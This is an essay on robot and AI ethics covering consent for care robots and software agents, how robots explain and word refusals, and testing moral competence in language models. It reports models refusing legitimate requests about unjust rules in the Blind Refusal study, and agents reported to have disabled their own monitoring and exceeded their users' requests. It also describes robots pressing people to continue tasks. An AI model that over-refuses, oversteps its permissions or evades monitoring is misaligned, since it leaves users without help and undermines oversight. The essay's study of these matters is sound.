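Capacity is the ability to consent, which courts usually judge by age and mental competence. Children, people with certain mental disorders and people who are drunk may lack it. A care robot would face this problem daily, and a single yes-or-no entry in a patient's record would not solve it, because a man with dementia may be able to refuse soup but unable to agree to a change of medication. Severe pain and morphine can both affect judgment, so a patient who begs for another dose may not be in a good position to accept its risks.

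Consent must also be voluntary. If a robot tells an old man that it will report him to his daughter unless he takes his tablets, his agreement is worth little. In medicine the patient also needs information about the risks, and lawyers call agreement based on that information informed consent.

People can attach conditions to their consent and can withdraw it at any time. Sarathy and colleagues imagine a diner who will accept more wine only if it is a 1991 Argentinian Malbec. A waiter who pours anything else does so without the diner's consent, even though she seemed to say yes. Another diner holds a palm over his glass and says "not yet", meaning the waiter should come back later. A robot that recorded this as a yes or a refusal would either pour too soon or fail to come back.

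### The plate, the child and the greeting cards

A diner who has finished may push her plate away, lean back as the waiter approaches or lay her knife and fork together. Each of these lets the waiter infer her actual consent to having the plate cleared. If she put the cutlery down that way by accident, the waiter has only apparent consent, which ends when she picks up her fork again. A customer who has left can't signal anything. When a man walks out of a bar leaving a little of the drink he has paid for, the waiter may presume that he would not mind losing it, unless his bag is still on the seat.

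Sarathy and colleagues suggest that a diner may also convey willingness by smiling after the waiter has taken hold of the plate. Designers should be wary of this cue, because by then the smile may express politeness or forgiveness. A robot that learned from such smiles would learn to take hold of plates before it had consent. The robot can ask instead, and if it makes a mistake with a plate, an apology is enough.

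A child chases his ball into traffic. Someone nearby has no time to ask him and pushes him clear, breaking his arm. Sarathy and colleagues explain this as presumed consent, because the child would have agreed if anyone could have asked him. But they also say that children lack the capacity to consent, so his hypothetical answer cannot justify the push. He might well have refused because he wanted his ball. His parents' likely agreement is a better justification, and the simplest is that a broken arm is much less bad than being run over. A robot could weigh norms against each other and reach that conclusion without any concept of consent.

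Presumed consent explains more when the person is an adult. It explains why the home-help robot that Calinescu and colleagues checked should call for help when its user is unconscious. If she is awake and says no, her consent can't be presumed, and anyone who wants the robot to call anyway has to defend overruling her.

Presumed consent is hard to rely on in law because whoever claims it must justify the contact, for example by showing that it was minor and customary. Sarathy and colleagues ask whether robots should be allowed to presume consent and, if so, whether designers should limit it to a few specific behaviours. Designers should limit it in this way where force is involved, because a robot that mistook a child waiting at the kerb for one about to run into the road could break the child's arm needlessly.

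The hospital cleaner has time to ask before throwing things away, but asking may itself be a mistake. A patient recovering from surgery has had visitors, who brought cards, flowers and his favourite Chinese takeaway. The cleaner throws out the food containers and some of the cards. Both belonged to the patient, who had said nothing about either. Sarathy and colleagues think the containers needed no separate permission, because someone who lets a cleaner in can expect the cleaner to remove used items. The cards were still cheering the patient up, and asking whether to throw them away would suggest that they looked like rubbish.

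A robot could avoid the problem by leaving the cards alone, which wrongs nobody. A half-full carton of noodles is harder, because the patient may want them for supper or may want the smell out of the room. The robot should ask him, since the question would offend no one here.

### A procedure for deciding

The cases suggest five questions a robot should work through before it acts. Most of them appear in Sarathy and colleagues' list of open research problems.

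1. Does the act need consent? It does if it would break a norm that protects somebody's body, belongings, space or private information. A robot needs no permission to take one path across a kitchen floor instead of another. But an act can begin to need consent halfway through, as when a student spreads out her books on a shared library table and they cross the middle.
2. Whose consent does it need? It needs that of the person whom the norm protects or, if that person lacks capacity, of somebody entitled to decide for them. This is often not the robot's owner. A robot vacuum cleaner that records video may have its owner's permission and still film a guest who knows nothing about it.
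3. What shows the consent? The words or conduct have to cover this act, under these conditions. When a maître d' says "May I?" and a guest holds out his arms, the guest has agreed to have his coat taken off. He has not agreed to a search.
4. If nothing shows it, what covers its absence? Custom or the robot's role may cover small things, and presumed consent may cover an emergency. Otherwise the robot should ask, or leave the matter alone.
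5. What will stop the act if the person withdraws consent? The robot must be able to notice the withdrawal and have a safe way to stop.

Suppose a care robot is about to wash a woman with dementia. Washing someone needs consent. Her son may have the legal authority to agree to her care plan, but she is the one being washed, so the robot should also look for her agreement that morning. She may show it by holding out an arm for the sponge. If she only looks confused, her son's agreement to the plan gives the robot some justification for going ahead, but the wash is not urgent and the robot can try again after breakfast. If she pushes the sponge away, it should stop and call a nurse. Continuing because any reasonable person would want to be clean would mean relying on constructive consent, which a morning wash does not justify.

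The fifth question is easy to neglect because the person may never withdraw consent. If a patient says "stop" while a robot is lifting her out of bed, the robot has to lower her gently rather than let go, and its designers have to plan that movement beforehand. An injection may already be finished by the time a patient objects. A robot should therefore have clearer consent before it begins an act that is harder to undo.

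### What the robot's software would need

Sarathy and colleagues describe the software that such a robot would need, but they did not build it. Most basically, the software must be able to interrupt behaviour that engineers usually treat as automatic, such as approaching people, looking at them and gesturing. If a patient flinches, the robot has to stop its friendly lean forward as well as whatever it was about to do with its hands.

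The robot also needs general knowledge about property and roles to conclude that a cleaner's duties outrank the patient's ownership of an empty food container but not of a card. It must combine speech with what it sees and keep track of objects, or it will overlook the bag on the bar seat. It has to represent actions at a suitable level of detail. People consent to a robot picking up a glass, not to the angle of its elbow, and they may feel differently about a robot handing round knives than roses. It must also recognise who may lack the capacity to consent and give people the information they need. In an emergency, it has to reason about conflicting norms fast enough to help.

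To recognise consent, they propose rules that link each cue to a behaviour. One rule might be that if a diner covers his glass, the robot does not pour. In 2019 they doubted that statistical language processing would be enough, because it could not represent how the force of a remark changes with context. A guest who asks a bellhop "Can you pick up my bag, please? It's quite heavy" is requesting help, not asking about the bellhop's strength. Current language models usually understand such requests, so this reason for using rules is now much weaker.

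Rules still have the advantage that people can inspect them. A sensible design might use a language model to interpret the cue, then store the result in a fixed form that states who agreed to what, on what conditions and until when. The robot would check this record before each act and delete the entry if the person changed her mind. The record should also show whether she agreed or was only presumed to agree, so that a nurse reading it the next day would not mistake a presumption for actual consent.

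This work does not show how well a robot would recognise consent in practice. Sarathy and colleagues want researchers to find out partly by repeating older experiments. For instance, studies have found that people generally prefer a robot to approach from the front. A new version could vary whether the person has consented to the approach, and might show that consent matters more than direction.

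### Whether anyone can validly consent to a robot

Naomi Lintvedt, a legal researcher at the Norwegian Centre for Computers and Law, thinks that robotics researchers use the concept of consent too loosely. In a 2022 talk, *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction*, Lintvedt asked, "Consent from whom; how; and to what?" and quoted the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's warning against "lazy or casual appeals to consent". One slide linked to a news story about a chess-playing robot in Moscow that had broken the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The boy, who had presumably agreed to play chess, had not agreed to have a machine grip his hand, and at seven his agreement would not have counted for much.

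Lintvedt develops the criticism in *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024). Researchers treat "consent" and "informed consent" as interchangeable, although the meaning of consent varies between fields of law and between countries. They also concentrate on information privacy, although a robot with a body intrudes on physical privacy too. The confusion could harm people in care homes. A resident may sign a form that lets a robot store video of her room, and staff may then assume that she has also agreed to let it lift her out of the bath.

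This criticism applies less to Sarathy and colleagues than to most, because they separate informed consent from the other forms and offer the law only as a guide to everyday norms. But they still call several different things "consent", including a police officer's power to ignore a refusal. A designer can keep their distinctions but use "consent" only for actual willingness and call the rest excuses or justifications.

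Lintvedt also claims that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be hard or even impossible to obtain, because people cannot understand what the robot can do or what it is for. Their "yes" or "no" would then be neither informed nor free.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025), by computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, gives a reason to think that better explanations would not solve the problem. Social robots work by triggering instincts that evolved for dealing with living things. Even infants follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's. Someone can know that a robot feels nothing and still respond as though it did, just as people grow attached to film characters they know are invented.

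In several experiments, machines gained power over people by acting in social ways. One robot got passers-by to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script that matched their cultural background. In another experiment, a computer drew intimate information out of people by first sharing "secrets" of its own. In a third, the researchers told participants they could quit a menial task whenever they liked. When someone tried to quit, a robot pressed them to go on, and almost half obeyed, although many believed the robot was broken or mistaken.

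Berzuk and colleagues distinguish two ways a robot's design can undermine consent. The robot may give a false impression of what it can do, such as by turning its painted eyes away while a hidden camera stays on. It may also put so much pressure on people that the decision is no longer really theirs, however much they know. Both problems are worse for some users, and the paper's main example is a small humanoid robot for autistic children. An engineer could explain how the robot works to the parents but probably not to the child, whose behavior the robot is meant to change.

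The experiments show that robots can influence people who know what they are dealing with, but not that such people can never consent. Slightly more than half the participants in the menial task did not obey, and a human supervisor might have kept just as many at work. A patient's consent to an injection is also still valid if a kind nurse made it easier to say yes. Berzuk and colleagues point out that a robot, unlike a person, is not open to influence in return, which makes its charm harder to resist on fair terms. This is a good reason for stricter safeguards, though they do not call for a ban. They ask designers to reduce the gap between what a robot seems able to do and what it can do, and to protect people's freedom to decide, above all about whether to deal with the robot at all.

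A hospital could follow this advice by having a person explain the robot and ask for the patient's agreement while the robot is out of the room. Consent to individual acts must happen with the robot present, but the robot can at least refrain from arguing. When a patient says she wants to stop, the robot should stop and not tell her that it will be sad.

Some social techniques help people refuse. Berzuk and colleagues mention robots that hesitate before they take a plate from a restaurant table. The robot is not unsure of itself, so the gesture is slightly deceptive in their sense. But it gives the diner a second to put a hand on her plate. Removing it for the sake of honesty would leave her with less control.

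### Permission for software agents

Software that acts through somebody's accounts raises the same questions, even though it doesn't touch anyone. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's Dots, personal assistants within ChatGPT, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user lets them access. In December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20-a-month plan.

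Like a cleaner let into a hospital room, an agent given access to an account can do almost anything there, though the user has agreed to much less. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users choose what the assistant may do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. Ortiz (2026) notes in *Dots opens up* that purchases through a feature called Wallet need the user's approval.

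OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a television its user recently bought is now $300 cheaper. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy without being asked, then starts a refund request once the user approves. Looking up the policy takes little effort, is private and does no harm, so the dot can reasonably presume consent. It waits for express consent before requesting the refund because that means making a claim in the user's name.

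In a less simple example, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event that its user is organising, and helps to rearrange the shifts. The organiser can permit it to write to the volunteers, but only a volunteer can agree to work on Sunday instead of Saturday. An agent that updated the rota with the organiser's permission and then told everyone would have changed the volunteers' shifts without their consent.

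Agents can also be wrong about who is speaking. Sarathy and colleagues describe a man in a coffee shop who hugs a stranger from behind because her clothes and handbag look like his wife's. Similarly, a fraudster can send an email that says "yes, go ahead and pay" and appears to come from the agent's owner. The man's mistake was reasonable, but trusting the email would not be if the agent could confirm the payment through the owner's own app.

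Emergencies rarely justify an agent spending money without asking its owner. A bystander at a roadside emergency may have no time to consult anybody, but an agent can usually reach its owner by phone, and almost all purchases can wait for a reply. If an airline cancels a flight at three in the morning and one seat is left on the next plane, the agent may have to decide alone. The owner could prepare for this by authorizing the agent in advance to rebook up to a certain price. Pausing the agent afterwards would prevent further purchases but would not refund a non-refundable ticket or unsend an email.

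An agent can also exceed its permission by reading too much into an ordinary request. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than their users asked. An instruction should authorise only what the task clearly requires. "Find me the cheapest flight to Lisbon" permits the agent to search, but not to buy the ticket or close a browser warning that gets in the way.

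Terms and conditions are the hardest case. Berzuk and colleagues describe "take it or leave it" contracts, which the customer cannot negotiate. When an agent clicks "I agree", the owner may not even have seen the terms. Contract law gives more weight to outward conduct than to a person's state of mind, so the click might commit the owner to terms they were never willing to accept. The agent should at least point out unusual terms, such as a subscription that renews itself or a right to copy the owner's contacts, and wait for the owner's answer.

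An agent cannot ask its owner about everything. Privacy research cited by Berzuk and colleagues has found that people's decisions about their data often fail to match their stated preferences. Somebody who has to approve forty requests a day will soon tap "yes" without reading them, and those taps will show very little about what they are willing to permit. An agent should save its questions for money, commitments and messages to other people, and word them so that the owner knows what will happen. A busy person can answer "Cancel your internet contract today for a fee of $80?" but not "Allow changes to your accounts?"

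## Moral communication

Some moral talk happens before an act, as when an agent asks its owner whether to cancel a contract, but much of it happens after somebody has broken a norm. People then criticise one another, explain themselves, make excuses and apologise. Malle regards regulating one another's behaviour as the most important social function of morality, and people can only do that if they voice their judgments. A nurse may be right that a colleague was careless with an ampoule, but if the nurse says nothing, the colleague will probably do the same tomorrow. Speaking up lets the colleague admit the mistake or reply that the label was wrong.

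A robot that makes a good moral decision also needs to explain it. Suppose the robot at the bedside decides to look for another doctor when the patient begs for morphine. That is the right choice, but if the robot leaves without explaining, the patient won't know why it left.

### Justifications and excuses

What someone should say about a norm violation depends on whether it was intentional. A justification presents the agent's reasons for an intentional act as good enough, while an excuse presents the causes of an unintentional violation as grounds for less blame. These correspond to the intentional and unintentional branches of the Path Model of Blame.

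Suppose a patient tells a care robot, "I rang ten minutes ago and you didn't come." If the robot heard the bell, it might justify its choice by saying, "I heard you, but the man next door was choking, so I stayed with him." The patient could object that a nurse was already there. If the robot didn't hear the bell, it might offer an excuse, such as "My microphone had failed, so I didn't know you had rung." The patient could object that the robot could have tested the microphone before its shift.

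Malle points out that someone who replies this way is asking the offender to consider an option it overlooked or valued differently, and to take it into account in future. The robot would have to work out whether a test would have revealed the fault, and then start testing its microphone every evening. If it confuses the two kinds of explanation, it will mislead people, for example by blaming its software when it had decided to ignore the bell.

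Sometimes neither a justification nor an excuse is good enough, and the robot should apologise. Since Malle requires a robot to learn from blame, though not to feel hurt by it, an apology from a robot that will ignore the bell again tomorrow is worthless. A robot that cannot change its own behaviour could at least pass the complaint to somebody who can, and tell the patient it has done so.

### What a truthful explanation requires

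To explain an intentional act truthfully, an agent needs access to the reasoning that led to the act and an accurate memory of it. Malle notes that anyone can make up a plausible story without either. Some psychologists have doubted that people have such access, but Malle thinks the doubts do not extend to people's reasons for acting. He expects that engineers could give a robot reliable access through meta-reasoning, in which a system keeps track of its own reasoning.

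In the morphine case, the robot looked for another doctor because a weighted comparison gave that option the lowest penalty. When it makes such a decision, it should store the options, its weights and its estimate of the risk. Otherwise, if the hospital changed the weights overnight and the robot recalculated in the morning, it might give the patient reasons that had played no part in its choice.

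The record of weights and penalties alone would not explain anything to a patient. As Malle says, the robot has to put its reasoning into the terms people use for their own, whatever form the calculation took. It could say, "I wanted to ease your pain, but nobody had approved another dose and it might have slowed your breathing, so I went to find a doctor." Malle also suggests the robot could look for an acceptable explanation before it acts, as a social test of the plan. This test would catch many bad plans, but not all. For example, relatives who want a quiet evening may readily accept "to help her rest" as the robot's reason for sedating their mother.

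Some systems make moral judgments without explaining them. In a 2026 experiment, people asked the AI system Delphi moral questions through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated both versions high in moral competence and considered them trustworthy. But neither version justified its verdicts, which counted as a shortcoming, and participants hesitated to rely on such systems in future. The missing justifications may explain this hesitation, but testing that would require a comparison with a version that gave reasons.

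Language models can easily give reasons for a decision, but it is harder to know whether those reasons had anything to do with it. Briggs, Williams and colleagues warn in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* against relying purely on such models in robots that deal with people, because the models of the time combined pieces of text regardless of whether the result was accurate or moral. Current models are far more accurate and choose their words much better, so the warning is now too broad. But a robot could still limit the risk of invented reasons by having the language model put the robot's stored record into plain words without adding anything.

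### Five conditions for accepting a command

A robot needs to explain its refusals as well as its actions. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that a command must meet before a robot accepts it. The table applies them to a patient's command to give another dose of morphine, assuming the robot is in good working order.

| Condition | Question for the robot | Answer in the morphine case |
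|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do it? | Yes, it has given injections before |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it? | Yes, it has the drug and a working arm |
| Priority and timing | Can I do it now? | Yes, its other tasks can wait |
| Social role | Does my role oblige me to do it for this person? | No, a patient cannot order a controlled drug |
| Permissibility | Would it violate a norm? | Yes, no doctor has approved the dose |

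The robot should tell the patient which condition the command doesn't meet. If it says "I need a doctor's approval, and I'm trying to reach one," he knows what would change the answer. "I don't know how" would be a lie, and "not now" would leave him waiting for a dose that isn't coming.

Briggs and Scheutz built a simple version for a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Its central rule was

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

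which means that agent α adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to do φ and no permission to refrain. An ordinary supervisor could create most obligations, but some commands required an administrator. The demonstration used one principle of permissibility, that any agent may refrain from an unsafe act.

In the demonstration, the Nao stood on a desk and obeyed commands to sit down and stand up. The operator then told it to walk forward, although it was close to the edge. It accepted the goal, but its sonar detected the drop, and it said that it could not go on because there was no support ahead. When the operator repeated the command, the robot had already detected the drop, so it rejected the goal before trying to move and said that walking forward was unsafe. The operator then promised to catch it, and it walked forward at the next command.

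The same command failed first because the robot could not carry it out and then because of a norm, and the robot explained each failure differently. The operator could change the robot's answer by supplying new information, but the robot accepted the promise without evidence. That may be tolerable when the robot risks only its own fall, but a robot would need to check a patient's assurance that "the doctor said it's fine." Briggs and Scheutz wrote the explanations by hand for particular kinds of failure and presented the work as a proof of concept.

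When a robot decides whether to obey an instruction, the speaker's role is as important as safety. Briggs and colleagues describe a robot that follows a stranger down the street because the stranger told it to. In another example, a contractor asks for one more plank and the robot tears it off the neighbour's fence. Briggs and colleagues suggest that the robot could have inferred permission if the contractor had specified the fence. That inference would be mistaken unless the neighbour had agreed, since the contractor cannot consent for the neighbour.

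A robot's refusals can change what people do. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues review, participants told a Nao robot to knock over towers of coloured cans, including a red one that it had just finished building. The robot protested when someone chose the red tower, and began to show distress if they repeated the command. Nearly everyone who chose the red tower while others were still standing responded by sending the robot to another tower first. The robot would give in after three repeated requests, but about a third to a half of participants ended the task before then.

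A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the experiments tested people's reactions, not the robot's moral reasoning. The robot also felt no distress. To get the same effect without deceiving anyone, a designer would have to find out how much of it comes from the robot's objection alone.

### When a question implies a yes

A robot can seem willing to do something wrong before it has accepted or refused a request. If someone says "punch Sean" and the robot asks which Sean, it implies that it would punch one of them. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) explains that many robots, to save time, ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before they do any moral reasoning. On a hospital ward, a patient might ask for double his usual dose, and the robot might ask whether he wants tablets or an injection, even if it would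 never give him a double dose.

Jackson and Williams tested the effect on 58 people. They first watched a video in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, said that an experiment had been running all night on one of two computers. Participants then rated whether it would be permissible for the robot to knock over a computer, and whether the robot would think so, on scales from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). In a second video, a person asked the robot either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over. In both versions, the robot asked whether to choose the one on the left or the right. Participants then answered both questions again.

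Ratings of whether the robot would approve, and of whether participants themselves approved, rose more among the 29 people who had seen the request to knock over a computer. Both differences were about one standard deviation, which psychologists consider large, with 95% credible intervals from roughly 0.5 to 1.6. The Bayes factors were 331 and 310, so the data were more than 300 times as likely if the videos differed in their effect as if they did not.

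Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request, rather than the robot's question, may have changed the ratings. Somebody who works in the laboratory presumably knows whether a computer matters, so viewers may have inferred from the request that knocking it over was acceptable. Hearing the idea repeated might also have made it seem less shocking. To separate these explanations, another group would have to watch the person make the request and the robot say nothing. Viewers also gave their ratings straight after the video, so the ratings do not show a lasting change in their norms.

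The remedy is worth adopting even if the effect turns out to be smaller. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, propose that a robot should apply its moral reasoning to every possible meaning of an ambiguous command before it responds. If every meaning is impermissible, the robot doesn't need to know which one the speaker intended. It can tell the patient who wants "double the usual" that it can't exceed the prescribed dose in any form. If only one meaning is permissible, it can offer that one.

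### How to word a refusal

Refusing a request on moral grounds implies that the person should not have made it. The refusal threatens the person's "face", the term linguists use for the public image that people want to keep. Briggs and colleagues expected people to prefer refusals whose harshness matched how wrong the request was.

Fifty-eight people watched videos of the robot Pepper teaching two people to play the board game Battleship. When one player left to take a phone call, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there was money in the absent player's wallet. The robot responded with a mild question, such as whether the player should really be asking for this, or with a rebuke that called the request wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

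Participants thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the hint, and they liked the robot less after it. The evidence that they found the mild question too gentle for the wallet was weaker, and the question did not clearly make the robot less likeable. Briggs and colleagues infer that a robot that is unsure how serious a request is should choose the milder reply, at least if the goal is for people to like it. The absent player, however, might reasonably prefer a robot that was less likeable and more emphatic about her wallet.

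The two replies did not differ in their effect on whether people thought the request permissible, and neither suggested that the robot might comply. This is consistent with Jackson and Williams's view that a robot weakens a norm by seeming willing to comply, but does not prove it.

In a follow-up with 118 people, men liked a male-presenting robot more after it gave strong refusals, but liked a female-presenting robot less after it did the same. A designer could make a female-presenting robot more popular by having it refuse more meekly, but this would build into the robot a prejudice that should not be on the ward.

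Mott (2024), in *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, compared a wider range of replies. In Mott's scenario, Sam, Riley and a robot are building a circuit. While Sam is out of the room, Riley makes one of four requests: to hand over the code that Sam needs to collect payment, to cheat on the team's time, to agree that Sam is unqualified, or to play a harmless prank on Sam. The robot gives one of four replies:

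- a blunt one, which calls the request "absolutely wrong"
- a familiar one, which begins "Hey friend" and jokes about getting into trouble
- a formal one, which apologises and says that "on this team, we don't ask such things"
- a vague one, which only expresses surprise that Riley asked.

This gives 16 combinations. In one experiment, participants played Riley, made the requests to a physical robot and went through all 16 combinations. In the other, people watched videos online. They expected the robot to adjust its politeness to the request, but preferred direct or formal replies to the familiar and vague ones. Mott calls this "bounded proportionality". The robot should be firmer about the payment code than about the prank, but should not copy every technique people use to soften criticism.

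The preference makes sense because the vague reply leaves Riley unsure whether the robot will hand over the code, and "Hey friend" claims a friendship the robot does not have. But the participants were judging replies to requests that the researchers had written, so their ratings do not show which reply would stop a real colleague from cheating. Some participants also asked whether a robot should be monitoring or rebuking people at all.

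### When a machine may criticise a person

Unlike a refusal, which responds to a request, criticism may be uninvited. Malle observes that people of low status are not always free to criticise others, and presumes that robots will have low status. A robot may therefore sometimes have to withhold criticism even when its judgment is correct.

Malle's hardest case is a robot in a military unit. Soldiers are often reluctant to report their comrades' violations, including violations of human rights. A robot would not share this reluctance and could expose these crimes, but if loyalty keeps the soldiers silent, they will probably reject a robot that reports their comrades. Malle suggests that the robot may first have to earn enough trust to be allowed to enforce norms. It should then declare that it is obligated to report violations, to warn the soldiers and remind them of the rules.

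If the robot announced its duty to report what it saw only after soldiers had come to trust it, they would have spoken in front of it under a false impression and would feel betrayed, with good reason. It should announce the duty on its first day, even if trust then takes longer to develop. The army could also separate reporting from rebuking. A robot may have no standing to lecture a sergeant, but its commanders can give it a duty to report, and that duty does not depend on whether soldiers like the robot.

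People also disagree about who should criticise. In a survey for the same dissertation, Mott asked 40 people to imagine their first day as a "Robot Behavior Designer" and to assess how robots should respond to a colleague's sexist remarks. Participants largely agreed that a good response teaches the offender something. Many objected to a robot that apologised after an insult, because the apology misplaced the blame and implied to women who were listening that the remark was acceptable. But some thought everyone on a team should speak up, others thought criticism should be left to the team's leaders, and several did not want a robot to take part.

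Malle suggests that a robot working with a teacher or police officer could quietly point out a violation that was about to happen, without the anger that makes people defensive. A hospital robot could tell a nurse, out of the patient's hearing, that she had not yet cleaned her hands. She could then clean them before there was anything to blame her for. The reminder would also do less damage if the robot were wrong, because she could reply that she had used the gel outside the door.

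However, such a robot may not really have low status. If it records what it sees and reports to management, a cleaner may hear its criticism as the manager's. Unlike a senior surgeon, the cleaner cannot safely argue back. A hospital should therefore decide what the robot may comment on and let staff see and dispute its reports. The robot should still immediately warn anyone who is about to inject the wrong drug, whatever their rank.

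Malle also hopes that robots will refuse immoral orders more consistently than people, who often obey authority against their better judgment. A robot does not need anyone's approval, and its polite refusal could encourage a human colleague to refuse too. This is plausible, but a robot's resistance to pressure helps only if the robot can tell immoral orders from acceptable ones.

### Refusing to help people break bad rules

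Language models refuse requests from very large numbers of people, and some of those requests are for help getting round rules that do not deserve obedience. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models distinguish these rules from ones that do deserve it. They generated 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule, such as one from a journalist facing censorship under an authoritarian government. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, landlords, schools and employers. Some requests involved just rules and served as a control. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, somebody applied the rule unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception.

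The researchers gave the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified each response without being told which model had written it. A response counted as help only if it contained concrete advice for getting round the rule. Two human reviewers checked 200 classifications and agreed closely with GPT-5.4 on whether a model had helped.

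The models declined to help in 75.4% of the 19,430 responses about rules that did not deserve compliance. They helped in the other 24.6%, compared with only 4.2% for requests about just rules, so whether a rule deserved compliance had some effect on their responses. Danger explains only part of the refusals, because the models still declined 59.6% of the time when an automated check found that helping would require no independently dangerous knowledge.

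GPT-5.4 judged that in 57.5% of the responses about bad rules, and in more than half of the refusals, the model had considered whether the rule deserved compliance. The human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 made this judgment too often, so the true shares are probably lower. Still, many models seem to have recognised a reason against the rule and then refused anyway. In terms of the five conditions, they treated the existence of a rule as if it settled what was permissible.

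Refusing less often would not solve the problem. Grok 4 helped with the most requests about bad rules (58.0%), but it also helped with 33.5% of those about just rules. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the requests about bad rules. Pattison and colleagues rate Claude and Gemini best at engaging with whether a rule was legitimate, but no model both helped often against bad rules and firmly refused to undermine just ones.

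Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, suggests that training models to follow their own rules makes them too eager to enforce other people's rules on users, though the experiment did not test this explanation. While preparing the study, Lazar asked two AI systems to help find people who had sought advice on internet forums about getting round unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's Codex simply refused, while Claude explained why it was reluctant and was reassured when Lazar addressed its concerns. When a system explains its refusal, the user can correct a misunderstanding, as the operator did by promising to catch the Nao robot.

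A model also has to act on a story it cannot check. The researchers' cases gave the facts and made the injustice obvious, but a real user may leave out whatever makes the rule reasonable. Suppose a woman asks how to slip into a ward after visiting hours because her father is dying. A model could tell her that wards often make exceptions for dying patients and that she should ring the night nurse now. The researchers would count this answer as a failure to help because she asked how to slip in, but ringing the nurse may be her quickest way to his bedside.

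## Testing moral competence in language models

A model that tells the woman to ring the night nurse has performed well, because the advice is good however the model produced it. The model may have weighed her father's condition against the reasons for the ward's rule, or it may have given the advice only because "ask the staff" is a common reply to questions about hospitals. The difference would matter if the woman had a bad cough and the patient in the next bed had a weak immune system.

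*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) defines moral performance as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Malle and Scheutz's account is broader and includes elements such as moral vocabulary and answering to others, but the *Nature* definition adds a condition that could apply to each element. A machine would have to detect violations, make decisions and explain itself on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

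The locked morphine pump doesn't meet this definition, because it refuses whether or not a doctor has approved the dose. A tester could check whether a model meets the definition by changing one fact at a time. The model's answer should change if a doctor has approved the dose, but not if the request comes on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

Haas and colleagues want to test models for moral competence because doing so helps to predict what a model will do, establish how far the public should trust it, and justify calling it moral. Prediction matters most to a hospital, because it can test a model in only a tiny fraction of the situations the model will meet.

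### Three problems for testers

A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham who co-wrote their paper, explains in UAB Reporter (2026) that models have absorbed the moral test questions experts wrote for people, along with commentary on the answers. Testers therefore need new questions, including some for which the expected answer is wrong.

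One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother, as would happen if a man donated sperm to his infertile son and the son's wife. A model that matched the story to more familiar ones might condemn it as incest. A competent model would recognize that nobody had sex with a relative, and would address whether everyone had agreed freely and what the child should be told.

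Testers should also ask the same question in different forms. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations, moral and non-moral, can bear on a decision, and that their relevance depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told in spring or summer makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose varying many such details within each question and checking whether a model responds only to those that matter.

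Moral pluralism is harder to address, because norms vary between cultures and professions, and better-designed questions cannot remove that variation. The paper suggests that a worldwide effort to write tests for particular cultures may be necessary. Such tests might produce results similar to those of the audit in which four models largely ignored national differences in whom people would help first.

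All these tests observe only a model's outputs, so they cannot prove that the relevant considerations produced the answer. But people judge one another's competence in much the same way, and an imitation that responded correctly to every relevant change in new cases would be hard to distinguish from competence.

Most earlier tests could not distinguish moral competence from the ability to predict human judgments. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed existing evaluations and concluded that they focus mainly on whether models can match human judgments. A model can do this by learning what people tend to say, including their mistakes. Similarly, someone could perfectly predict the public's answers to arithmetic questions, both right and wrong, without knowing any arithmetic.

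### The tests of 2025

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested models' moral reasoning as well as their verdicts. They gave 12 short moral cases from published datasets to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each case, a model had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any further information that would help. Members of the public did the same tasks. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

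The researchers turned these choices into a score β for each model on each task, with the human answers set at zero. The probability that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the human one is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 at identifying relevant features, so it would win about 58% of such comparisons. It did significantly better than the human answers on four of the five tasks, and no model did significantly worse on any.

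One of the 12 cases was the story Kohlberg's interviewers made famous, in which a man considers stealing a drug for his dying wife. The story was almost certainly in the models' training data. The published cases also made the task easier by leaving out everything irrelevant and using words such as "steal" that signal a moral problem.

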